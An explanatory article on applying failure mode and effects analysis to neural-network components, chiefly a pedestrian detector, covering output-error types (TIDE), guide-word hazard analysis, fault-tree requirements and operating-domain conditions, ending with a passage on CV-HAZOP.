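# Defining Machine-Learning Failure Modes by Output Error, Input Condition or Internal Cause

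## What a failure mode is, and why a neural network makes it hard to name

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method in which a team lists how each part of a product could fail, why, what would happen as a result and what to do about it. The team records this in a table with one row for each way of failing. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the steps for military equipment and excluded software. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes and human action, in any combination.

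That wider scope now includes neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on example data. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires analyses such as FMEA. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked what happens to the standard's requirements when a component learns its task from data. A car maker that uses a network to find pedestrians still has to fill in the column headed "failure mode", but it is not obvious what to enter there.

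### A valve, row by row

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a mechanical part. *Failures and failure analysis*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, uses the example of a shutdown valve in a gas pipeline. The valve is the *item*. Its two main *functions* while it is open are to stay open during normal operation and to close when an emergency signal arrives.

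A *failure mode* is, in IEC's definition, the "manner in which failure occurs". The textbook summary adds that it is independent of the cause. The valve's five main failure modes are failing to close on command, leaking when closed, closing without a signal, closing too slowly and failing to reopen. A fault in a spring or a seal would be recorded separately, as a cause. A *failure cause* is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure. Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, notes that it can originate in specification, design, manufacture or use. The *failure effect* is the consequence of the failure, for the valve or for anything beyond it. The Department of Defense wants analysts to record effects on the item itself, on the next level up and on the whole system.

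Two rows of the valve's table might look like this. The modes and causes come from the textbook summary; the scores are illustrative.

| Function | Failure mode | Possible causes | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close on an emergency signal | Fails to close on command | Broken spring; blocked return line for the hydraulic fluid; debris in the valve | Gas keeps flowing into the emergency | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
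| Stay open in normal running | Closes without a signal | Failure in the hydraulic system; leak in the supply line | Production stops | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

The scores run from 1 to 10. On the scales of AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry bodies that share an FMEA handbook, a severity of 10 marks the worst effects and an occurrence of 10 marks a cause that analysts expect extremely often. Detection runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a 10 means that the existing checks have very little chance of catching the problem. A valve that has stood open for months gives no sign that its spring has snapped, hence the 7 in the first row. Multiplying the three gives the *risk priority number*,

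RPN = severity × occurrence × detection,

which lies between 1 and 1,000 and traditionally told the team which row to work on first.

Failures with equal products can carry very different risks. The trade magazine Quality Digest compares a failure with scores of 10, 8 and 3 to one with scores of 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. The joint handbook has therefore replaced the product with a rating called action priority, which gives severity the most weight, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the German association's quality centre. Under both methods, severity rates the effect and occurrence rates the cause, so an analyst who enters a cause in the failure mode column will also have trouble scoring the row.

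### Labels that move with the level of analysis

Whether a fact belongs in the cause, failure mode or effect column depends on which item the analyst has chosen. In the valve's table, a broken spring is a cause. In the spring manufacturer's table, "breaks" is the failure mode, metal fatigue is a cause, and a valve that stays open is the effect. For the engineer responsible for the whole plant, "valve fails to close" is one of several causes of a larger failure, an emergency shutdown that does not cut off the gas.

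*Failures and failure analysis* makes the same point with a pump. The pump failed because its bearing failed, the bearing failed because nobody lubricated it, and nobody lubricated it because the maintenance procedures were inadequate, and so on up to management. In the Department of Defense's procedure, analysts first treat a replaceable module as a system in its own right. The failures they find at its inputs and outputs then become the module's failure modes in the table one level up. So analysts can't say whether something is a failure mode or a cause until they have chosen the item they are analyzing.

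Computing has a parallel vocabulary, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranges as a chain from fault to error to failure. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If a programmer forgets leap years when writing a billing program, that mistake is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. On 29 February an input activates it, a wrong day count appears in memory (the error), and if nothing overwrites the count in time, a wrong bill goes out (the failure). A component's failure is in turn a fault in the system that contains it, so the chain repeats one level up.

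Unlike the valve's table, this scheme includes the input that turns a dormant fault into an active one. It also allows for uncertainty about causes by defining a fault as what an investigator has judged or supposed to be the cause. Both points matter for neural networks, where the input often explains most of a failure and the cause is often a guess.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, point out that the error of a learned component is its distance from a reference value, which need not be a written requirement. "Output error" is a safer name for that distance, because Avižienis and colleagues use "error" for a hidden internal state.

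### A detector that misses a person

A car drives down a city street at night. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a neural network, which returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". A man steps out from between two parked vans, well away from any crossing. The nearer van hides him from the waist down. The network returns boxes for both vans and for a cyclist further on, but none for the man. The car does not slow down until the driver brakes.

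Later, someone reviews the recording, draws a box around the man and labels it "pedestrian". That label is the *ground truth*, the reference engineers use to judge the network's output. By that standard, the network has made a *missed detection* because it failed to report an object that was present. The opposite mistake, a *false detection*, would be a "pedestrian" box around a road sign or empty pavement.

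An engineer will have trouble investigating this near miss as she would the valve, because nothing in the detector broke. A snapped spring differs from the one on the drawing, but the network's weights are exactly what training produced, and its arithmetic ran as intended. Salay and colleagues note that some failures described in the literature only appear specific to neural networks. For instance, a neuron that randomly changes its connections is an ordinary fault in the underlying software. The faults specific to machine learning lie in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, all of which are in place before the car's first journey.

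In the terms of *Failures and failure analysis*, the miss is a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design or the process will remove. Given the same image, the same network will leave out the box again. This complicates the occurrence score. A spring's failure rate is evidence about the spring, but the rate at which this detector misses people depends just as much on how often people step out from between vans at night on the streets where the car drives.

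There is also no document that states the right answer for each image. The valve has a stated requirement to close, perhaps within ten seconds of the signal. The Department of Defense has analysts derive failure modes from such requirements and from limits for each output. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work, suggest that tasks like recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify in full, because people learn such categories partly from examples and cannot reduce them to rules. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same difficulty in defining what it means for a car to be in an image. Smith and colleagues add that the specification is often incomplete by design, since a team that could write it in full might not need machine learning.

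A pedestrian detector can be partly specified. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement for the vehicle as a whole, and Salay and colleagues show that partial rules can help at the component level. For example, if no pedestrian is nine feet tall, a simple filter can reject some false detections. But there is no complete rule that gives the correct boxes for any image. Developers use data instead, and the National Academies observe that a specification made of data will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

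Ground truth is a less reliable standard than a specification in other ways too. People draw the boxes, and the National Academies note that a box may be missing, badly placed or labelled with the wrong class. An output can also match its reference and still be dangerous. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping function that locates lane markings precisely and measures the distance to them correctly, but roadworks have made those markings obsolete, so the car drifts into the next lane. The definition from Avižienis and colleagues allows for such a case, because it also counts a service as failing when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

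As a last resort, the investigator could look inside the item. An FMEA divides an item into elements and gives each one its function before it looks for failure modes. This is easy for the valve, which has a spring, a gate and seals. A network has layers and connections, but nobody assigned any of them the function of finding heads or legs. Researchers may be able to identify such functions after training, but Salay and colleagues argue that the division would be an accident of the training run, and that retraining on slightly different data could change it arbitrarily. They make this argument mainly against networks that drive the whole car from raw sensor data, but they extend it to single components that are too complex, and a pedestrian detector could well be one of those. If they are right, an investigator can't trace the detector's failure to an element with its own function, as one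 can trace a pump's failure to its bearing.

Salay and colleagues conclude that any fault can only raise the component's error rate, so there is just one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and the existing rules for software are enough. This is true as far as it goes, but a table with the single row "incorrect output" would be of little use, since a missed pedestrian and a spurious box on the pavement have very different effects. The question has remained open since 2017. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, still list the lack of an agreed failure definition among the field's main challenges. The single failure-mode column in their own FMEA table includes a change in the inputs (drift), a weakness of the model (brittleness) and a defect of the output (hallucination, or unsupported content).

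### One event, three rows

We can record the case of the man between the vans in the table in three ways. Suppose further tests show that the detector relies partly on the painted stripes of pedestrian crossings, because most of the people in its training images were standing on them. This kind of mistake is familiar. The National Academies mention a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Without the stripes, the detector can still recognize a fully visible person in good light, but not a person who is half hidden in the dark.

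| Row named by | Failure mode | Failure cause | Failure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output error | Reports no pedestrian where one is present | Darkness and a half-hidden figure; reliance on crossing stripes | The car does not brake |
| Input condition | Performs poorly on partly hidden pedestrians at night | Reliance on crossing stripes; few such scenes in the training images | Missed detections, so the car does not brake |
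| Internal cause | Treats crossing stripes as evidence of a pedestrian | Most pedestrians in the training images stand on crossings | Missed detections away from crossings; perhaps false detections on empty ones |

An *output error* is a difference between the model's output and the correct one, and an analyst needs only the output and the ground truth to record it. An *input condition* is a describable property of the input, such as darkness or occlusion (one object hiding part of another), under which errors are more frequent. One near miss cannot establish an input condition, because "more frequent" is a statistical claim. An *internal cause* is a property of the trained model that produces errors, and it usually starts as a hypothesis that an analyst must test by experiment. These three terms correspond roughly to the failure, the input pattern that activates the fault, and the fault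 itself in the chain of Avižienis and colleagues.

The three rows don't contradict one another, and all describe the same detector at the same level. With the spring, the valve and the plant, each label belonged to a different item, so choosing the item determined which label was the failure mode. The reliance on stripes has no component of its own whose table could list it as the failure mode, so all three descriptions are candidates for the same column.

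The choice between them should depend on how well each kind of list serves the purposes of an FMEA. One test is *completeness*, or whether the list can have a row for every failure that might occur, which the Department of Defense names as the objective of the analysis. Another is *overlap*. If the same near miss fits both a row for night and a row for occlusion, a team that counts it under each will overstate how often the detector fails. The third test is which *remedies* a row suggests, since the IEC says the purpose of the analysis is to find out what needs treatment. A maintenance crew can learn what to replace from "broken spring" but learns much less from "reports no pedestrian where one is present".

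## Naming failures by what is wrong in the output

Salay and colleagues support their claim that there is only one kind of failure by pointing out that conventional software also fails mostly through incorrect outputs. That is a good argument against a separate kind of failure analysis for neural networks, but it doesn't show that the analysis needs only one failure mode, because engineers distinguish many kinds of wrong output in conventional software. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme from 2020 with 29 failure modes for software functions alone.

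### Three ways to get a stop sign wrong

Wrong outputs are worth separating because they do different harm. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a neural network that finds road signs in camera images.

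Hawkins derives three requirements for stop signs, each of which would have its own row in an FMEA. The network must detect a sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, because a car that gets the information too late can't stop comfortably. It must keep false detections below a limit, because a car that brakes for no reason risks a rear-end collision. And it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a car staying on the motorway may brake abruptly if a sign for exiting traffic is misplaced.

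Even requirements this concrete can be ambiguous or incomplete. Under the requirement on false detections, where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false detections, or that the network must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence. On the first reading, a network processing 30 frames a second could still report a false stop sign about every three seconds. A network could also meet the 95% requirement on average by finding nineteen signs out of twenty in every frame, even if it never finds the twentieth.

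### Deriving the rows with guide words

A team can produce such rows before any failure occurs by using *guide words*, prompts that help analysts think of ways a system could deviate from what it should do. Guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes HAZOP as a method in which specialists from several disciplines meet and ask what "no", "too much" or "too little" would mean for the system they are studying.

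A version for computer systems, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied SHARD and a second method to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They found that many of the hazards came from timing mismatches, premature actions and misread system states, without any component failing. That is a reason to keep "early" and "late" when analysing a detector. They are easy to forget because developers usually test detectors on still images.

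For the pedestrian detector, the five words might give these rows:

| Guide word | Row for the detector | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Reports no pedestrian where one is present | The car does not brake |
| Commission | Reports a pedestrian where there is none | The car brakes without reason and the car behind hits it |
| Value (class) | Reports a pedestrian as a cyclist | The car predicts the wrong movement |
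| Value (position) | Draws the box too high, too low or too small | The car misjudges the distance |
| Value (number) | Draws two boxes around one pedestrian | The car plans around a person who does not exist |
| Late | Reports the pedestrian after the last moment for braking | The car brakes too late |
| Early | Delivers its boxes before the radar data for the same moment | The car pairs a box with the wrong distance |

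"Value" needs three rows because a detector's output has several parts. Campean and colleagues make this a general rule by choosing failure types according to the kind of variable each output is. They start from the seven types of functional failure in the joint AIAG and VDA handbook: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. Their example is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and reports both the limit and the distance to the sign. Distance is continuous, so the system can overstate it, and "exceeding function" makes sense. The speed limit is a category, so a 50 sign read as 80 is a wrong category, not an excessive value, and they drop "exceeding" and "degraded" for such outputs. They also add an eighth type, "early function", so that different teams don't file the same event under different headings.

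Campean and colleagues found that a correct speed limit that arrives late is hard to classify. It could count as an intermittent function if the car can make up the delay, or as no function if it can't. Engineers would then have to judge the effect to name the failure mode, although an FMEA keeps the two in separate columns. The researchers recommend grading delays in the specification beforehand. Their evidence is a single case study that they worked through themselves, so it shows that engineers can use the scheme, but not that two teams would use it the same way.

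The analysis can be done at more than one level. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) combines the guide word "no" with the attribute "action" for an underwater robot, which drifts in the current if it takes no action. Object detection has its own entry at a lower level. "Misclassification", which would be a row in a detector's table, is a cause in the robot's table, as the broken spring was in the valve's.

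### Six types of error and what each one costs

Guide words give a team its rows but not the numbers to fill them. Developers usually report a detector's *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines all the rows into one number. After deriving the three stop-sign requirements, Hawkins also combines them into one, an mAP of at least 0.90, and adds that the team must justify that this figure satisfies all three. That is hard to do, partly because mAP measures position by how much two boxes overlap in the image, not in metres on the road.

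The overlap measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a third of its width too far to one side, the IoU is 0.5. The usual rule counts a prediction as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object not already matched to another prediction.

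Next, the evaluation software sorts all predictions by the confidence the detector gave them and works down the list. At each confidence level it computes

precision = correct predictions / all predictions so far

recall = correct predictions / all labelled objects

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes, often given on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector that misses many people and one that reports many people who aren't there could both score 60.

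*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) breaks the score down by type of error. An earlier method by Derek Hoiem and others sorted only false detections and relied on people to group similar classes. TIDE needs only the predictions and the ground truth. It counts a box as well placed at an IoU of 0.5 or above and as background at 0.1 or below, and it assigns every error to one of six types.

| Type | Test | Example | Simulated correction |
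|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A well-placed "cyclist" box on a pedestrian | Change the class |
| Localization | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "pedestrian" box around the head and shoulders only | Move the box to the labelled position |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "cyclist" box around the head and shoulders | Delete the box |
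| Duplicate | Right class, IoU of at least 0.5, but a more confident box already matches the object | A second box on the same pedestrian | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object | A "pedestrian" box on a road sign | Delete the box |
| Missed | A labelled object without a correct box and without a classification or localization error | No box on the man between the vans | Remove the object from the count of labelled objects |

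The man between the vans shows how much the result depends on the thresholds. Suppose a better detector boxes the visible part of him, from the waist up, which is 45% of his height. Hawkins requires annotators of road signs to box the whole sign even when part of it is covered. Under the same rule for people, the man's labelled box reaches down to his feet, the IoU is 0.45, and TIDE records a localization error. If the annotators had boxed only what they could see, the same output would be correct.

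The last column of the table contains TIDE's main idea. To find out what a type of error costs, the tool corrects all errors of that type in the saved predictions, leaves the rest alone and computes the score again. The cost is the gain in average precision,

ΔAP = AP after the correction − AP before it.

This calculation uses only a file, so the network doesn't need to be retrained. Bolya and colleagues applied it to Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The detector scored 61.7. Correcting missed objects would add 7.0 points, localization errors 6.2, background errors 4.1, classification errors 3.3, "both" errors 1.2 and duplicates 0.2.

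These gains add up to 22 points, but making all six corrections at once adds 38.3 points and brings the detector's score to 100. The totals differ because removing false detections helps more when few other errors remain. Older tools avoided this discrepancy by correcting the error types one after another and recording the gain from each step, so the total always came to 100. Bolya and colleagues showed that this method overstates the effect of whichever type is corrected late in the sequence. When they swapped the order of background and classification errors, the gain attributed to background errors fell sharply.

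Separate figures for each type of error also reveal side effects that the overall score hides. Bolya and colleagues looked at a modification of Mask R-CNN that adjusts the model's confidence according to its estimate of how well it has outlined an object. The overall score rose only from 58.1 to 58.3. The points lost to localization errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8, but those lost to background errors rose from 4.5 to 5.1 and those lost to classification errors from 3.1 to 3.6. A car maker would want to know before installing such an update that it produces fewer badly placed boxes but more detections of objects that aren't there.

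These figures depend on the chosen thresholds and the quality of the labels. When Bolya and colleagues raised the upper threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the points lost to localization errors rose from 6.2 to 55.1 and those lost to background errors fell from 4.1 to 0.3, although the predictions were the same. They also found that bad annotations accounted for 50 of the detector's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and 30 of its 100 most confident localization errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misaligned boxes and 829 wrong classes in the training part of KITTI, a standard driving dataset of street scenes. When a detector finds one of the unlabelled objects, the evaluation counts a background error.

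ΔAP is also unsuitable as a severity or occurrence score in an FMEA. It measures how much a type of error lowers a benchmark result, and a pedestrian at 10 metres counts as much in that result as one at 100. Bolya and colleagues say that the importance of each error type depends on the application. A doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand as long as the system has found it, but a robot arm needs an object's exact position to grasp it.

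### TIDE in current use

Researchers still use the six types in 2026, and not only for street scenes. Adeniji (2026) applies them to blood smears in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that missed objects still lower the score of a detector of small objects in drone images by 10.2 points and background errors lower it by 6.4, after improvements of 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively.

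The recent additions mostly deal with things the six totals can't show, such as whether two detectors fail on the same objects. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, match the predictions of two models to the same labels and list the objects found by both, by only one and by neither. In their comparison on COCO, the model with the better overall score missed objects that the weaker one detected. A car maker switching to a better detector could therefore miss some pedestrians the old one found, even if the new one misses fewer in total. They also added noise to the images for a single model and were surprised that it detected some objects it had missed before. The method starts from the labelled objects, so it doesn't yet compare false detections.

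The total for an error type can also rise because the detector has improved. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) compares models that outline objects, and warns that TIDE's localization figure does not directly measure outline quality. If a model starts to find objects it used to miss but places them badly, those errors move from "missed" to "localization". For a pedestrian detector, that would usually be progress, since locating a person badly is better than missing them.

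Other researchers try to predict the type of error while the detector is running. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) labels each predicted box "correct" or as one of five types of error, using TIDE-compatible rules, and uses the network's internal activity to estimate how likely the box is to be wrong. The estimate has to exclude missed objects, because they have no predicted box whose activity could be examined. The method therefore can't warn about missed pedestrians, the most dangerous error in the pedestrian detector's table.

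The types don't reveal the cause either. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, found that localization errors come mainly from the part of the network that assigns classes, rather than the part that positions the boxes. An engineer who read "localization" as a diagnosis would start work on the wrong part.

### From missed frames to a missed person

TIDE evaluates each image separately, but a car acts on a sequence of images. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over a longer approach might have no effect.

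Two of the three researchers behind the single-failure claim later built an analysis around this. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sorts wrong outputs into "misperception patterns". One pattern is a missed detection within 20 metres of the car, and another is a drive in which that happens in at least 30% of the frames. A pattern is hazardous only in certain scenarios, such as when a car is waiting to turn left while another vehicle comes towards it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) classifies sequences of errors over time. Each pattern still consists of incorrect outputs, so the 2017 claim still formally holds, but the safety analysis now depends on distinguishing between the patterns.

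In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a limit on misses per image from the safety target for a whole system. His example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. A neural network checks camera images for the sign, and further software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images.

The starting point is a *fault tree*, a diagram that works down from an unwanted event to the failures that could bring it about. Here the unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert. One branch leads to the flight warning system and another to the braking controller, which may malfunction because of hardware or because the sign detection lets it down. Aviation practice gives failure probabilities in such a tree only to hardware. Pai departs from it and gives one to the network as well, although the network's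 mistakes are deterministic. His justification is that the images themselves arrive with some probability, so one can define

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x on which the output is wrong.

This is the same dependence on the streets and the people in them that complicated the occurrence score for the pedestrian detector.

In Pai's tree, the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. Confirmation fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

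P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12,

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m images it misses. The result reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 failures in 10,000. So a network that misses a tenth of all images can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. They show the same sign from nearly the same place a fraction of a second apart, so whatever hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds a sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai answers that he uses the assumption only to set the requirements,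 and that engineers must check them on realistic sequences. This is reasonable as long as they test the complete confirmation step against its own limit and don't rely on the limit per image instead.

Pai calculates that testing even the per-image figure requires about 26,400 independent images to estimate the error rate to within 0.012, with a one in a thousand chance of being further off. He also leaves out false detections for now, which makes the requirements too optimistic. An output row can therefore be given a number in a fault tree, but so far only one row at a time.

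### Accurate and still dangerous

An output can cause harm without departing from the ground truth, a case that none of these rows covers. The lane-keeping function that precisely follows obsolete lane markings is an example, and Smith and colleagues built a classification around such cases. They sort *hazard contribution modes*, the ways a learned component's output can put the surrounding system into a dangerous state, by whether the output is accurate and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation.

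| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | Lane keeping follows markings that no longer apply | Lane keeping places the lane boundary further away than it is, and the car drifts |
| Unexpected performance | A drone avoids a collision by turning left, as it learned to, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

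The scheme works because it separates two easily confused limits on how far an output may be from its reference value, one for accuracy and one for system safety. Hazard contribution modes therefore include accurate outputs that are past the safety limit, which an FMEA of the component would never list as failures, and leave out inaccurate outputs that are harmless. Smith and colleagues want engineers to use the modes alongside an FMEA, and they don't regard their list as complete.

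In the accurate but dangerous cases, somebody chose the wrong reference. If the annotators had labelled only the markings that apply, instead of all the markings they could see, following the old ones would be an ordinary output error. Likewise, the drone's turn is accurate only by the reward it was trained on. But a team can choose the right labels only if it has already thought of roadworks. A row that says "correctly detects lane markings that no longer apply" also describes the road as well as the output. The distinction between expected and unexpected performance can't be made from the output alone, because it depends on what the developers saw in validation. Smith and colleagues concede that this distinction makes little difference to the harm, but it is useful for choosing countermeasures.

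### When the output is a sentence

TIDE can manage with six types because a detector's output has a fixed form, which the tool can compare with the labelled boxes.

Suppose the car maker instead uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it in ordinary sentences. When asked what is ahead, the model answers that there are two parked vans and a cyclist and that the road is otherwise clear. This answer omits the man and makes a false statement about the road, which could count as one error or two. If the answer had been that somebody might be standing near the vans, it would be hard to decide whether the model had detected him. The answer might also place the man on the pavement, describe him as waiting when he is walking, or describe everything correctly but wrongly conclude that the car can keep its speed.

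The guide words still work as prompts here, with "omission" covering the missing man and "commission" an invented one. But most of the other mistakes fall under "value", which had three parts for a detector and has no fixed number for a sentence describing a street. Wrong relations between objects, unsupported conclusions, contradictions and misleading emphasis could each have a row, and a reviewer could split any of them further. No single correct sentence can serve as ground truth either, so no set of corrections is certain to turn a wrong answer into the right one.

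Engineers can restore the fixed form by restricting what the model may answer. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) tests such models on predicting boxes around surgical instruments, so the six error types apply again. The study counts errors of each type instead of computing gains in average precision. These counts should be compared with care, because misses are counted per instrument and the other errors per predicted box. If the answer has to remain free text, a team can follow *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), which allows an "unknown failure mode" for any output. This makes the list of failure modes formally complete, but an engineer can't estimate a severity for "unknown" or design a test for it.

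## Naming failures by input conditions that experts list in advance

Failure modes that name input conditions help a test team decide whether to send its cars out in rain, after dark or past rows of parked vans. An output error such as "reports no pedestrian where one is present" is clear, but it doesn't help with that decision. Engineers can also list these conditions before anyone has trained a detector, either by working through a standard list of driving conditions or by asking what could go wrong between the light leaving a street lamp and the data reaching the software.

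### A standard vocabulary for the street

An automated car's maker has to state the car's *operating domain*, the conditions in which it should work safely. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for this, arranged as a tree with three main branches. The near miss with the man between the vans involved conditions from all three.

| Branch | Some of its attributes | The near miss |
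|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Type of road, lanes, junctions, crossings, roadworks | City street, no crossing nearby |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, fog, illumination | Night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the car's own speed | Two parked vans, a cyclist, a pedestrian |

Many attributes are defined in units. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British forerunner of the standard, suggested bands for rain, from light (under 2.5 millimetres an hour) to cloudburst (over 100). It defined day as 2,000 lux or more, night as below 1 lux, and everything in between as "low-ambient" light. A street with working lamps would usually fall in the middle range, so a row called "night" could leave out most city streets after dark. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) has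 since replaced Khastgir's document.

Under the ISO standard, a developer who names an attribute without subdividing it accepts everything below it in the tree. Allowing "rain" therefore includes cloudbursts, so the maker of a car that can only handle light rain has to specify light rain.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats an operating domain as a set of tuples (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), each with one value per attribute, such as (city street, no rain, night, parked vehicles). An FMEA team can go through the values one at a time and ask whether the detector might perform poorly under each, although there are soon too many combinations to test. ISO similarly requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the domain to see how much of it they cover. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024)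 extends the idea to learned components, where the requirements for the whole system also determine what the dataset must contain.

ISO concedes that no practical definition will cover everything a car may meet, so it wants the car to have a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its domain. The manoeuvre may help in a cloudburst, but it would not have helped the man between the vans, because night, parked vehicles and pedestrians are ordinary parts of a city car's domain.

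Occlusion made him hard to see, and Khastgir's taxonomy has no attribute for that. It describes what is in the street, not how the street looks from the camera. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a study of perception with vision-language models, ran into a similar limit and had to add concepts to ISO's list to describe complex scenes in enough detail. The standard also gives all its attributes equal importance, so a team can't tell from the tree which conditions are likely to cause trouble.

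### From a guide word to a hazard

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, set out to list only the troublesome conditions, to work out which images belong in a test set for computer vision. There are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels, so nobody can test them all. Testers also cannot test one image from each class, because nobody can define a class such as "all images that do not show a car" in mathematical terms.

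Zendel and colleagues considered FMEA but chose HAZOP, which uses guide words, because it suits systems about which little is known at the start. The guide words in the previous section described deviations in a detector's output. Zendel and colleagues also apply them to everything that comes before the output.

Their model follows light from a source, through a medium such as air or fog, off objects and into a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. The model divides this path into seven *locations*: light sources, medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. A "hazard" in this model is any circumstance that causes a loss of information, whether or not anyone could get hurt. The analysts assign each hazard to the location where it first arises.

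Each location has *parameters* that describe its state. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The analysts used 52 parameters in total and 17 guide words. Seven of the guide words belong to every HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"), and the other ten deal with space and time, some of them in pairs such as "close/remote" or "faster/slower". That makes

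52 parameters × 17 guide words = 884 combinations.

For every combination, the analysts asked what it could mean, what would follow and how that might degrade the result. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* shows the outcome for the location "light sources", the parameter "intensity" and the guide word "no":

1. Meaning: the light source is off.
2. Consequence: no light from this source reaches the scene.
3. Hazard: underexposure, if no other light sources are on.

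This is entry 123. Entry 124 has the same meaning but a different hazard, camera noise that creates "fake effects". To use such an entry, a team checks that its meaning and consequence can occur in their task and rewords it if it is too general. For the pedestrian detector, entry 123 might become "pedestrian under a street lamp that has failed". The likely output error is a missed detection, while entry 124 could produce a false detection. If the test data contain no such image, the team can use the entry as a rough specification for a new one. The reworded condition is close to a "triggering condition" in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard.

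Other combinations led to conditions that are much harder to think of without a prompt:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer to the camera than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for real |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses them with one another |
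| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between the lenses project the outline of the aperture | The algorithm takes the outline for an object |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear through underexposure |

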